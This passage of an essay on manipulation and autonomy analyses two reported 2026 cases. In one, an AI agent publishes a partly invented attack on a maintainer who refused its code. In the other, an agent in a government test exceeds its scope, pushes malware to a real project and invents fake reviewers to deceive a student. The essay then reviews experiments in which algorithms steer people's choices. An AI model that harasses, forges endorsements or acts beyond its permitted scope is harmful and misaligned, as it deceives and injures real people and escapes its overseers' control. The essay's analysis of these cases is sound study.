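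Asking the person first would remove much of the problem. Wall notes that people run their own lives partly by making binding commitments, such as marriage. If a gambler asks a casino to turn him away, its refusal next month carries out his own choice. But a person may also autonomously choose a life in which she no longer decides anything. For Wall that life is not autonomous, because autonomy has to continue after the choice. He discusses John Stuart Mill's view of polygamous marriage among the Mormons, which Mill thought women entered freely but still compared to slavery. An assistant that gets a user's permission on the first day to manage everyone she deals with would raise the same difficulty, especially if she could not withdraw it.

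Someone who arranges other people's circumstances for their good therefore probably owes them a way to contest what he does, and to make him stop, for as long as the arrangement lasts. A chance to complain is not enough, since a kindly master can listen to complaints without giving up control. This works well for a gambler, a patient or the user of an AI assistant, but it is much harder to provide when one arrangement affects many people at once. A town cannot leave lead in the air for the one resident who objects to removing it, so the most it can offer him is a vote and a hearing.

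## Two software maintainers pressured by AI agents in 2026

Anyone may read and reuse the code of open-source software, and volunteers called maintainers look after much of it. Outsiders propose changes through pull requests, which a maintainer accepts or refuses. On GitHub, the website that hosts many of these projects, other developers can watch and comment. In 2026, two AI agents tried to use those people to get code accepted. One told readers that a maintainer who had refused its code was prejudiced, and the other invented a reviewer who agreed with it.

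### A refused pull request

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a change that promised a small speedup. Willison (2026) thought the change was clearly AI-generated and noticed a row of crustacean emoji in the account's profile, which suggested it was running on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on the open internet. The agent went by MJ Rathbun.

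Shambaugh closed the request. He gives two reasons in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in every new code contribution, because reviewing takes volunteers' time. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found the possible speed-up himself and spent longer describing it than the change would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from making it. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having, so they would eventually have rejected the code whoever had sent it.

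The agent replied on GitHub with a link to a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog that attacked Shambaugh by name. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent wrote that he had closed the request because he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". It accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. It had researched him for the post, and it mixed what it found with details it had made up. In a second post, the agent wrote that the dispute had taught it that some contributors would block AI submissions whatever their quality, that a contributor's history could be used as a weapon, that blog posts leave a permanent record, and that it should fight back.

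The agent then published an apology but left the attack online. It also kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about how they received it.

### How much the agent did by itself

About six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. They described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, fix them, send in the fixes and blog about the work. They switched between models from several companies. Their messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, they usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went up. When the agent told them about the bad reaction, they wrote only that it should act more professionally.

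The operator also published the agent's "soul document", the file in which OpenClaw users describe an agent's personality. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, never to stand down when it was right, not to let humans or other AIs intimidate it, and not to "be an asshole". OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down was added, so either the operator or the agent may have written it.

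Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human did it all without an agent. One of his main pieces of evidence is a record showing that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, with the attack published eight hours in. A person is unlikely to have done all the typing, but the operator could have sent an instruction at any point in that time, and no outsider has seen the messages between the operator and the agent. The operator's version of events fits the first explanation, but the operator is anonymous and has a motive to play down their part.

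404 Media was more sceptical and called MJ Rathbun an "alleged" agent. It pointed to Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, where much of the apparent AI behaviour turned out to be human. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suspected that a person was playing a role through the agent, because she found the attack so unlike its earlier posts.

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether a person ordered the post, because either way somebody can now produce personal attacks with little effort and without being traced. Another reader replied that it matters a great deal, since a vague story about a runaway machine lets people pass off deliberate harassment as an accident. The person attacked is in the same position either way, but blame does depend on whether someone ordered the post. Whether an agent without intentions can manipulate anyone is a separate question, but the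 post had the same readers regardless of who ordered it.

### What the readers could do to him

The attack put two kinds of pressure on Shambaugh. The first was direct persuasion, since being called prejudiced could make him ashamed enough to give in. Because the attack used partly invented material to make him feel guilty, it fits Noggle's idea of psychological manipulation. The attack also told other people that he was prejudiced, which could change how they treated him. This second kind can be called reputational pressure through third parties, which means giving other people a worse opinion of someone so that the person has to face their reaction if they don't comply.

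Shambaugh took the second kind more seriously. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports his worry that a future employer's HR department might ask ChatGPT about him, and that ChatGPT would find the post and side with "a fellow AI". Among human readers, about a quarter of the comments he saw already supported the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full GitHub discussion. This is his impression, not a survey, but it suggests that the version people read first had some influence on them.

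Ars Technica's coverage of the story soon partly illustrated his worry about AI readers. The technology site attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. His blog blocked AI tools, and he guessed that a chatbot had invented the quotations when it could not open the page. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated them and withdrew the article. An AI tool had therefore added false statements about him to the public record, although they weren't hostile and had nothing to do with sympathy for the agent. Shambaugh also asked several chatbots to look into the affair, and they often broke off. He attributed this to their safety filters, while two readers pointed out that people had covered the agent's pages in text designed to make one company's models refuse. How an employer's software would treat the post is therefore unknown.

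The post was a poor way to get this particular change accepted. A blackmailer makes a demand first and keeps quiet if it is met, but MJ Rathbun published first, and accepting the code would not have made the post disappear. Ruth has a reason to switch research groups because the agent makes only one of them worse. Shambaugh had much less reason to accept the code, because his reputation would have suffered whether or not he did, though accepting it might have won over some of his critics.

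The post makes it harder for him, or any maintainer who has read about the case, to refuse the next request. Suppose that refusing a bad request is worth 5 to a maintainer, accepting it is worth 2, and a public attack subtracts 4. If an attack follows every refusal, refusing is worth only 1, less than accepting. Refusing remains better as long as fewer than three in four refusals lead to an attack. But many requests are borderline. If accepting is worth 4.5, a one-in-eight chance of an attack is enough to cancel the advantage of refusing. Occasional attacks would therefore do little to get terrible code accepted, but they could change many close decisions.

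A human contributor who thinks a project has treated them unfairly may still say so publicly, and the fear of such complaints probably keeps some maintainers fair. The agent's central complaint was partly accurate, since Shambaugh did close the request because of who had sent it. One reader of his blog thought he could have avoided the affair by refusing the request on technical grounds. The faults in the agent's post were its invented details and its attack on his character, neither of which an honest complaint would have needed.

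An agent is also harder to hold to account than a human critic, so its power over a maintainer is closer to domination in Pettit's sense. Shambaugh answered back the same day, but MJ Rathbun had almost no reputation to lose, its operator was anonymous, and anyone can copy or rename an agent.

### An invented reviewer

The second incident took place in July 2026 during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks from which AI agents are asked to retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them,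 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

These figures overstate how common the behaviour was in one respect. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by one agent. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, but AISI describes only one attempt to pressure a maintainer using invented people.

In that run, the agent wrongly concluded that a real open-source network scanner, whose developer had no connection with AISI, was related to its task. The agent opened a GitHub account under a human name and submitted a pull request containing malicious code. It wrote to two developers under invented names and posted a fake automated notice, meant for other AI agents, that the pull request had already been approved.

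Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, then warned on the project's page that the request contained malware. The agent denied it and opened a second account in the name of another person, who claimed to be a user of the program and to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, summarizes the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that it would read "as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

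Demir told Reuters, in an interview carried in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, that he had taken his opponent for a human "because it was clearly lying to me". SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he began to doubt his conclusion when two people contradicted him. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help him assess it, and found that he had been right. The maintainer closed the request. AISI's August report credits a human maintainer with catching the code and separately mentions that a member of the public had tested it, so Demir's role became clear only when Reuters found him.

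### What AISI could and could not establish

AISI had created some of the conditions for this behaviour. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, since a human attacker would have it too, and had switched off the filters developers normally use to block dangerous requests, to see what the models could do at their most capable. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding the permitted scope. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks lead models to use more transgressive methods. But agents also exceeded the scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or specifically told them not to.

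In August, AISI could not tell whether the agent had recognised that the people were real or had taken them for part of the exercise. It published a follow-up investigating this on 23 October. A model on a long task works from a condensed summary of what it has done so far. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that AISI edited such a summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, then had Mythos 5 continue from it. The rate of attacks did not fall. Sometimes the model agreed that going ahead would be harmful and then did so anyway. At other times it wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. AISI never saw it mistake a simulated target for a real person.

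The experiments cannot establish what the agent had registered in July, but they make a simple misunderstanding less likely. Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day and, according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from a particular point in the original run, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The run was already going wrong at that point, so the 83 percent does not measure how often the model would behave this way on an ordinary task.

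METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, does not appear to have published a review of the AISI incident by late October 2026. AISI announced in August that it intended to work with METR on an independent investigation, whose scope they had yet to settle. Anthropic also said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned a METR review. The agreement it later announced covers four other incidents in which its models reached the open internet by mistake, but the announcement leaves out the AISI case. The detailed accounts of the agent's reasoning therefore come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which built the model. Reuters independently checked the public part of the incident using archived GitHub messages and emails from the time.

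### Forged endorsement

The second account is an example of forged endorsement, which is support that the influencer produces but that appears to come from independent people. It can persuade a sensible person because agreement between independent people is evidence. Suppose a maintainer thinks a request is as likely to be harmful as safe. Suppose also that a competent reviewer approves nine out of ten safe requests and three out of ten harmful ones. After one approval, the request is three times as likely to be safe as harmful, so the maintainer should be 75 percent confident that it is safe. A second approval from an independent reviewer raises this to 90 percent.

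The author's own assurance adds nothing, since an author with something to hide would give it too. If the reviewer is the author under another name, the maintainer should stay at 50 percent, however many names the author uses. A maintainer who doesn't know that the two are the same will end up too confident. The second comment wasn't independent, so it had no value as evidence, and the agent therefore had reason to make it look uncoordinated.

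The project appeared to have a satisfied user who wanted the update and a reviewer who vouched for it, so refusing seemed to mean disappointing one and overruling the other. Neither existed, so the maintainer's circumstances had not changed, and refusing would have disappointed and overruled no one. Ruth is in the same position when she reads the forged complaints from group A. Forged endorsement is therefore closer to lying to someone than to turning people against them, although the lie is about other people.

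The same comment affected Demir differently. He was not deciding whether to accept the code, and nothing the agent wrote could remove any of the maintainer's options on his behalf. But his reputation was at stake. More than 20 employers had rejected him for summer internships, and he had turned to GitHub to build a record of useful work because some recruiters treat activity there as a sign of productivity. Two apparent developers, neither of them real, were now saying publicly that he had raised a false alarm. If the maintainer had believed them, he would have thought less of Demir, and so might anyone who later read the exchange. Demir would then have suffered the same sort of harm as Shambaugh.

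Fake accounts can change a person's social environment once real people believe the accounts are genuine. Two fake accounts may win over a maintainer, whose real approval then reassures the program's users, and larger groups of fake accounts can start the same process on a larger scale. In this case, the fake accounts only gave Demir doubts, because the maintainer sided with him.

### What the truth would repair

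The disclosure test gives a fairly clear result for the maintainer. Once they know that the agent controls both accounts, the endorsement no longer counts as support, and they face the same choice as before it. They may even be better informed, because honest contributors seldom invent reviewers, so the forgery is a good reason to refuse. Demir, too, would have had no reason to doubt himself if he had known that his two opponents were really one. AISI eventually informed the GitHub users the agent had dealt with and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind.

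This works only if the truth comes out in time. If the maintainer had accepted the code, users could have installed it before anyone exposed the second account, and the exposure would not have removed it from their computers.

Shambaugh, by contrast, knew from the start that his critic was an AI agent, why he had refused its code and which of its claims were false. This helped with the part of the attack that was aimed at him. He explains that because he recognised the author as an agent, he did not have to fear that an obsessive human might come after him physically. He could also see that the post's angry tone was no reason to reconsider. But what he knew had no effect on other readers, who could still find the post.

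Only the readers could repair that part, by learning the truth themselves. Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing his own account for them, and he believes it worked for the time being. The agent got more support where people linked directly to its blog, which suggests that his account helped when people saw it. But he cannot ensure that a future employer will see both accounts, and neither could the agent's apology while the original post stayed up without it. Ruth has the same difficulty with the members of group A.

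In the second case, some damage unrelated to any one decision also remains after disclosure. A maintainer who has met an invented reviewer has good reason to trust the next unknown reviewer less, and that reviewer may be a student like Demir, with a new account and a correct warning. Shambaugh argues similarly about his own case that hiring, journalism and law all assume that a reputation is hard to build and hard to destroy.

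### Why neither agent got its code accepted

Both agents failed, but for different reasons. Demir could test the claim that the second account was vouching for. When two strangers told him that the code was harmless, he ran it, and its behavior was stronger evidence than anything they could write. If the agent had forged support for a matter of taste, such as whether a program needed a new feature, he could not have tested it that way. Most of the evidence would have been reviewers' opinions, and invented ones would have been much harder to overcome.

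Nobody can test a claim about a maintainer's motives in the same way, so other things protected Shambaugh. His refusal rested on a project policy and on the task being reserved for beginners, neither of which depended on what strangers thought of him. He was also not deciding alone, since other maintainers joined the later discussion of the speed-up. He was unusually well prepared, too. He had experimented with AI agents himself, had removed his personal information from the databases of companies that sell it, and had a free day to write a reply. He doubts that the next thousand targets will be so lucky. His refusal stood, but it did him some harm, and he considers the attack on his reputation partly effective.

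AISI is similarly cautious about its own case, concluding that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several instances and depended on human vigilance, not on any technical barrier. A busier maintainer might have accepted the code before Demir saw it, and a less stubborn student might have deleted his warning.

These two failed attempts are also weak evidence about how often such pressure works, because successes would be harder to find. Demir and Shambaugh had something to report because they resisted. When a maintainer gives in to avoid an attack, the result is usually an accepted pull request that looks like any other, and a maintainer fooled by an invented reviewer has no reason to report anything.

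## Algorithms that steer people by setting rewards

Unlike the cases of Shambaugh and Demir, laboratory experiments also record the people who give in. In several experiments, an algorithm steered people by controlling only what happened after each choice. It sent them no argument, threat or false message.

### Fifty rewards on two squares

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained such an algorithm in two stages. They first fitted a neural network to records of people playing a simple game, so that it could predict a player's next choice from her earlier choices and the rewards they earned. They then trained a second network, which they call the adversary, to steer the first, because training the adversary on people directly would have taken far too long. The adversary scored a point whenever the simulated player did what the researchers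 wanted, and over a very large number of simulated turns it settled on the rewards that scored best. The researchers then used it to set the rewards for real players, while the first network tracked each player's choices to predict the next one.

In the main game, the player repeatedly picks one of two squares on a screen and sees either a smiling face, which earns her one cent, or a sad one. Before each pick, the adversary decides whether each square will pay, and her pick doesn't change that decision. The researchers choose one square as the target, and the adversary must get the player to pick it as often as possible. It must also place exactly 25 rewards on each square. Without that limit the task would be trivial, since the adversary could always reward the target and never the other square.

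The researchers built their model from the records of 484 people. When 157 other people played against the adversary, they picked the target 70 percent of the time on average, although both squares held the same number of rewards. Simulated players picked it 76.4 percent of the time on average.

The method works because players never see whether the square they didn't pick had a reward. In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target square several times in a row. Once the player was picking it consistently, the adversary placed the other square's rewards on turns when she was unlikely to pick that square, which Dezfouli and colleagues call "burning" them. It also began to reward the target only some of the time, which kept her there and saved rewards for later. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go straight back, so the adversary put a reward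 on that square just after they had left it. *Attractor Inversion* (2026), which fits smaller networks that are easier to interpret to people's choices, suggests that in this game the adversary mainly changes how people respond to unrewarded picks.

Suppose two squares, left and right, each hold 25 rewards. A player picks the left square 70 times and finds 20 rewards, and picks the right square 30 times and finds 5. She has been rewarded on 29 percent of her left picks and 17 percent of her right picks, so she will reasonably but wrongly conclude that the left square is better.

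In another task, the adversary controlled the order of pictures instead of rewards. Players had to press the space bar for a common picture but not for a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 turns. The adversary, which could not see anyone's responses in this task, moved more of the rare pictures towards the end, when people tended to make mistakes. The 139 players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect was small, but the adversary produced it by making a tedious task slightly harder, without teaching the players anything false.

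### Choice engineering

The game with the two squares comes from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). Choice architecture means nudging people using general psychological principles, without changing what the options are objectively worth. Dan and Loewenstein asked whether mathematical models of choice could do this better, and called that "choice engineering". One of their examples is a seminar organiser who has only a few exciting guest lecturers and must decide when to schedule them so that students keep coming all year.

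With 100 turns and 25 rewards on each square, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards in advance. An architect might simply put the target's rewards at the beginning and the other square's at the end. When Dan and Loewenstein tried this on a simulated player that keeps a running estimate of each square's rewards, the player picked the target 55 percent of the time. A schedule optimised for that kind of player reached 64 percent, and one that also adapted to each choice reached 70 percent. But schedules optimised for a different model of the player did worse than the simple one, at 53 percent when fixed in advance and 52 percent when adaptive.

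Dezfouli and colleagues had the same problem. An adversary trained on that simpler kind of simulated player scored only 58.1 percent against their model of humans, and the adversary trained on the human model scored 55.2 percent against the simpler player. An engineer with the wrong model of people therefore has little power to steer their choices.

Dan and Loewenstein invited other researchers to submit reward schedules and tested them on people, and an architect won. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem describe their winning entry in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025). It relies on the idea that people like regularity. At first, every second pick of the target square earns a reward, then every third, fourth and fifth, before the rewards become more frequent again. If the player tries the other square, the pattern stops and resumes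 only after she has committed to the target again. The algorithm puts the other square's rewards on turns when the target is also rewarded, or leaves them until the end.

The organisers recruited 3,521 players, 262 of whom faced one of the two versions of this algorithm. These players picked the target 69.8 percent of the time. The designers of the winning algorithm reported this result, but the organisers collected the data. The rate is almost the same as the 70 percent that Dezfouli and colleagues obtained with neural networks. The two groups of players may have differed, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that steering people in this game doesn't require a sophisticated model of them. Both algorithms responded to every choice and controlled everything the player could learn about the squares.

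The steering also cost players money. Players facing the winning algorithm tried to earn as much as they could, but on average they did no better than the 25 rewards expected from picking at random. Those who divided their picks fairly evenly between the squares earned 28, while the rest earned 24.6. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people visit the square the algorithm steers them away from less often, so the algorithm can hide more of that square's rewards, and their occasional visits then seem to confirm that it is not worth visiting. They say this produces a "false estimate of reality".

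### The algorithm as the other player

In the third task that Dezfouli and colleagues tested, the algorithm took the part of another person, the trustee in an investment game. In each of ten rounds, the player, an investor, receives 20 units worth one cent apiece and can send any number of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples what she sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. She gains from investing only if the trustee returns more than a third of the tripled amount.

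The adversary played the trustee and could return nothing, a quarter, half, three quarters or everything. The researchers had first recorded how 232 people played when repayments were random. People generally invested more after a round in which they got a larger share back. The adversary could use this tendency, and the researchers trained one version to earn as much as possible for itself and another to leave both sides with equal totals.

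The selfish version, which 209 people played against, began with generous repayments and then cut them sharply. In an early round, a player who invested only 4 units might get 9 back. Once players trusted it with more, it kept most of the money, and in the last round it returned nothing. It earned significantly more than the fair version or a trustee that repaid at random. The fair version, which 155 people played against, left the smallest gap between the two sides' earnings. It also started by building trust, but it used the larger investments that followed to even out the totals.

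Of the three tasks, this one is closest to manipulating someone's social environment, because the reward is how another party treats the investor. The early repayments are real money, but they are also evidence about what the trustee is like, and the selfish version makes that evidence misleading. If the investor knew its strategy before the first round, she could invest while it was still generous and then stop, or keep her 20 units every time. She would avoid much of the loss, but she still wouldn't have a trustee who shares fairly to the end, just as learning about the AI agent's messages doesn't give Ruth friendly colleagues in group A.

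Paying out early to attract larger sums is an old trick among human swindlers. The adversary was given records of ordinary players and a goal of earning more, and it found the trick without being taught how to swindle people.

### A planner for a shared pool

A team mostly from Google DeepMind used a similar method to help a group cooperate. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which four players share a pool of 200 units. Each round, a planner hands out units, and each player decides how many to keep and how many to return. Every unit returned adds 1.4 units to the pool, which can't grow beyond 200. The game ends if the pool runs out. Players' bonuses depend on what they keep.

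Suppose the planner always divides the whole pool equally, so each player starts with 50. The pool refills if everyone returns about 36 and keeps 14. A player who keeps all 50 gains 36 at once. The pool then falls to 150, but this reduces her next share by only 12.5, because the other three share the loss. If everyone reasons like this, the pool collapses. The planner could instead divide the pool in proportion to what each player returned last time. A player who returns nothing would then receive nothing, leaving her nothing to return in later rounds, so she would be permanently excluded.

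In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups for 40 rounds. Forty groups played under the equal rule, 40 under the proportional rule, 40 under an even mixture of the two, and 40 under a planner that the researchers had trained on simulated players to maximise the group's earnings.

| How the pool was divided | Groups that lasted 40 rounds with all four players still receiving units |
|---|---|
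| Equally | 5 percent |
| Even mixture | 30 percent |
| In proportion to returns | None, though 60 percent lasted with at least one player |
| By the trained planner | About 36 percent, while 65 percent lasted with at least one player |

Koster and colleagues report that players under the planner took home about 150 percent more than those under the proportional rule, the next best. The split was also more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4.

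The planner typically punished a player who had returned nothing by giving her nothing for one to five rounds, and then made her a more generous offer that let her take part again. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was fuller.

The researchers turned this behaviour into a rule they could explain to players. The rule shares a fraction (R/200)²² of the pool equally, where R is the pool's current size, and divides the rest in proportion to what each player returns. When the pool is full, at 200 units, everyone gets the same. The equal share falls to about a third of the pool at 190 units and about a tenth at 180. When the researchers explained the rule in advance in a second experiment, it produced about as much surplus as the planner, with less inequality. A retrained planner later produced more surplus than the rule, but players still judged the rule fairer and easier to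 understand, and preferred to play with it again.

In another experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their surplus grew from the first game to the third under the retrained planner but shrank under the proportional rule. If the planner's advantage had depended on players' inexperience, it should have faded as they played more.

Outside the laboratory, people usually depend on several groups at once, and some people belong to many more than others. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates this with a network in which every individual is the centre of a pool shared with its neighbours. Individuals with too few resources can't contribute. Equal sharing drove cooperation to nearly zero, while proportional sharing kept it at about half but with high inequality (a Gini coefficient of about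 0.65). A trained planner raised cooperation to nearly 100 percent, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

The simulation also suggests that a good rule may have to depend on a person's place in the network. The planner's behaviour suggested protecting poorly connected individuals from running out of resources, rewarding moderately connected ones for contributing, and redistributing the resources that accumulate around the best connected. But no people took part. The simulated individuals change strategy by a fixed formula based on rewards, so they cannot resent a planner or realise that it is steering them. The results may help with designing a rule, but they are not evidence that people would respond to it the same way.

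### Real rewards and a false lesson

In the game with the squares, the algorithm changed the player's circumstances and never told her anything false. Every smiling face earned her a real cent. But the algorithm steered her through her beliefs. Similarly, the agent recruiting for group B could let Ruth visit group A only on its worst afternoons. Everything she saw would be real, and group A would still be worth 10 to her, but she would think it was worth much less.

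The disclosure test mostly supports this reading. A player who knew where the rewards were could collect them, and even a rough description of the strategy would help. She would know that finding a square empty is weak evidence about her next visit to it, and that any remaining rewards assigned to the other square must appear before the end. So this is mainly psychological manipulation, done by arranging circumstances.

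The game misleads her, but it also makes her options slightly worse. When the winning competition algorithm puts a reward on both squares at once, she can collect only one, and nothing she learns afterwards will bring the other back. An adaptive algorithm can also move later rewards in response to how she acts once she knows the truth.

With the planner for the shared pool, by contrast, a player who returns nothing really does get less in the following rounds, so the lesson she learns is correct. The researchers' simplified rule still worked when they explained it, because knowing the rule gave players a reason to follow it. The planner influences players through their circumstances, as the dealership manager does by offering overtime pay, but it also takes options away, since a player has nothing to keep or return during an exclusion.

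The planner's good results do not show whether it treated players acceptably. Players could not talk to one another, vote on the planner or appeal against an exclusion. Koster and colleagues left these options out to test whether allocation alone could sustain cooperation. In earlier work, they had trained a planner to win players' votes, which is closer to what people could reasonably ask of someone who manages a resource they depend on. Explaining the rule also helps, because players can then predict what will happen to them, but they still have no say in it.

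### A few cents and a consent form

Neither square is a significant option in Raz's sense, so it would be odd to say that someone lost control of her life by clicking on one too often. Steered players in the competition also lost very little, earning perhaps three cents less than those who divided their picks more evenly.

Consent makes the experiments easier to defend, but it doesn't show that the choices were fully the players' own. The players agreed to take part, and ethics committees approved the studies, but players in the competition did not know that an algorithm was allocating rewards to bias them. They had accepted the game, the pay and the small risks, but not this influence. A player who learned where the missing rewards had been would probably disown her preference for the target, which Blumenthal-Barby suggests is a sign that the influence affected her autonomy. The damage was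 limited to a few trivial decisions and ended with the game.

It is unclear whether the method would work where the stakes are higher. Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering", according to CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked. The games made steering unusually easy. Players had no reason to prefer one square to the other at the start, made many quick choices and got all their information from the algorithm. People choosing a job or a friend already have preferences, make fewer choices and can ask other people.

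Evidence on nudges outside such games supports caution. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that corrected for the tendency to publish only successes and found that nudges have an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations. Their own algorithm's effect was 1.16. The two figures measure different things and can't be compared exactly, but the gap is very large. The researchers accept that the effect may be weaker in ordinary life, but argue that a better version of their algorithm could steer people more strongly.

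Outside the laboratory, an influencer can also have advantages that the researchers lacked, including months of records about one person and rewards that matter more than a cent. The person being steered would struggle to notice, since she would have to know about rewards she never received. Someone with access to the whole reward schedule might find it easier to detect the steering, and *Attractor Inversion* claims to offer the first practical method for auditing such schedules. So far, that claim rests on laboratory tasks like those described here.

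An algorithm could apply the method to a person's social environment wherever it controls when she hears from other people. Suppose an AI assistant handles Ruth's messages while she is deciding between the two groups, and both answer her equally often and equally warmly. The assistant passes on group B's replies at once but holds back group A's until she has given up waiting and is busy writing to B. She would gradually come to prefer B, although nobody had lied to her or changed their mind about her. Unlike the players in these games, though, she could phone someone in group A and ask why they hadn't replied.

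## Algorithms that change who is connected to whom

Ruth can phone group A because she already knows someone there. An algorithm that suggests whom she should meet or drop could influence her earlier, by changing who is around her when she makes up her mind. In online experiments, two teams of researchers changed the links between players to make groups more cooperative. A third team arranged who could see whose voting intentions so that one of two equally large parties would do better.

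### Sixteen players and their neighbours

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had people play an online game in groups of 16. Each player started with links to about four others, her neighbours. In each of 30 rounds, she either cooperated with all of them, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents, or defected against all of them, which cost nothing and gave nothing.

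Suppose a player has five neighbours who all cooperate, so she receives 50 cents. If she cooperates too, she pays out 25 cents, and if she defects, she keeps it all. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but if everybody defects, nobody earns anything.

In each round, the game also picks 5 percent of all pairs at random and lets one member of each pair form a link with the other, or break the link if they already have one. That player knows whether the other cooperated in the last round, and the other can't veto the change.

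Shirado and Christakis then added 16 bots, simple programs that took part as players, and gave each a link to one person. The bots always cooperated and offered their human neighbours optional extra chances to make or break links with other people. The researchers compared three kinds of offer, with eight groups for each and eight more without bots.

| What the bots offered | Cooperating in the first round | Cooperating in the last round |
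|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1 percent | 36.4 percent |
| A change to a link chosen at random | 67.2 percent | 68.1 percent |
| A new link to someone who had cooperated | 69.9 percent | 31.7 percent |
| A chance to drop someone who had defected | 60.4 percent | 79.4 percent |

The groups that could drop defectors happened to start lowest, so part of their rise may be a return to a normal level. But they also finished 11 points above the average starting level of all the groups. Bots that only cooperated, without offering any changes, made no real difference, nor did bots that copied their neighbour's choice from the previous round.

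A cooperator who drops a defector saves 5 cents a round and loses nothing, while the defector loses 10 cents a round. Shirado and Christakis call this "decentralized ostracism" because no central authority punishes anyone. As cooperators grouped together, they gradually came to earn more than defectors. People were also more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did, so even a defector became more likely to cooperate after dropping another defector.

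In a further experiment, a single bot with five links raised cooperation in a group of 16. It cut its links to defectors and formed links with cooperators. It then suggested that its cooperating neighbours drop their own links to defectors, and once they had none, it introduced them to more cooperators. Introductions eventually made up more than half of its actions, although bots that only made introductions had made cooperation worse. By the later rounds, the bot had moved to the edge of the network, and the people kept up cooperation largely by themselves.

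### A planner that kept defectors among cooperators

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) used nearly the same game but with a single planner, which recommended links to make or break. Players could accept or refuse. The planner had information about every link and everyone's last choice, whereas Shirado and Christakis's bots had information only about their own part of the network. Like the planner that divided the shared pool, it learned from simulated players.

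Groups of 16 then played 15 rounds. On average, 69.5 percent of players cooperated at the start. At the end, 42.8 percent cooperated where links never changed, and 57.0 percent did where recommendations were random. The share was 61.2 percent with a planner that used a fixed rule, modelled on the earlier bots, to separate defectors from cooperators, and 77.7 percent with the trained planner. Each figure comes from 11 or 13 groups.

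The trained planner almost always recommended links between two cooperators and always recommended breaking links between two defectors. Early in the game it also recommended many links between cooperators and defectors, but later it increasingly advised cooperators to cut those links. Cooperators ended up in a large, densely linked core, while most defectors were at the edge with only a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators.

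McKee and colleagues had expected cooperation to depend on making defection unprofitable, as earlier work suggested. But under their planner, defectors on average never earned less than cooperators, so players had no financial reason to switch. The researchers suggest that a taste for fairness or for doing what others do probably played a part, but they did not measure motives, so this remains a guess. If it is right, both projects changed who was connected to whom, but they influenced people in different ways. The bots that helped people drop defectors made defecting less profitable, as Smith made refusal worse for the admitting officer, while the planner mostly changed whose behaviour people saw.

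To check that they had understood the planner, the researchers wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule recommended cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8 percent of the time in the first round and 72.2 percent in the last. It worked about as well as the trained planner in 14 new groups. The researchers also tested whether the number of links explained the result. Cooperation fell under a planner that produced about as many links regardless of who had cooperated, and it collapsed under one that created as many links as it could.

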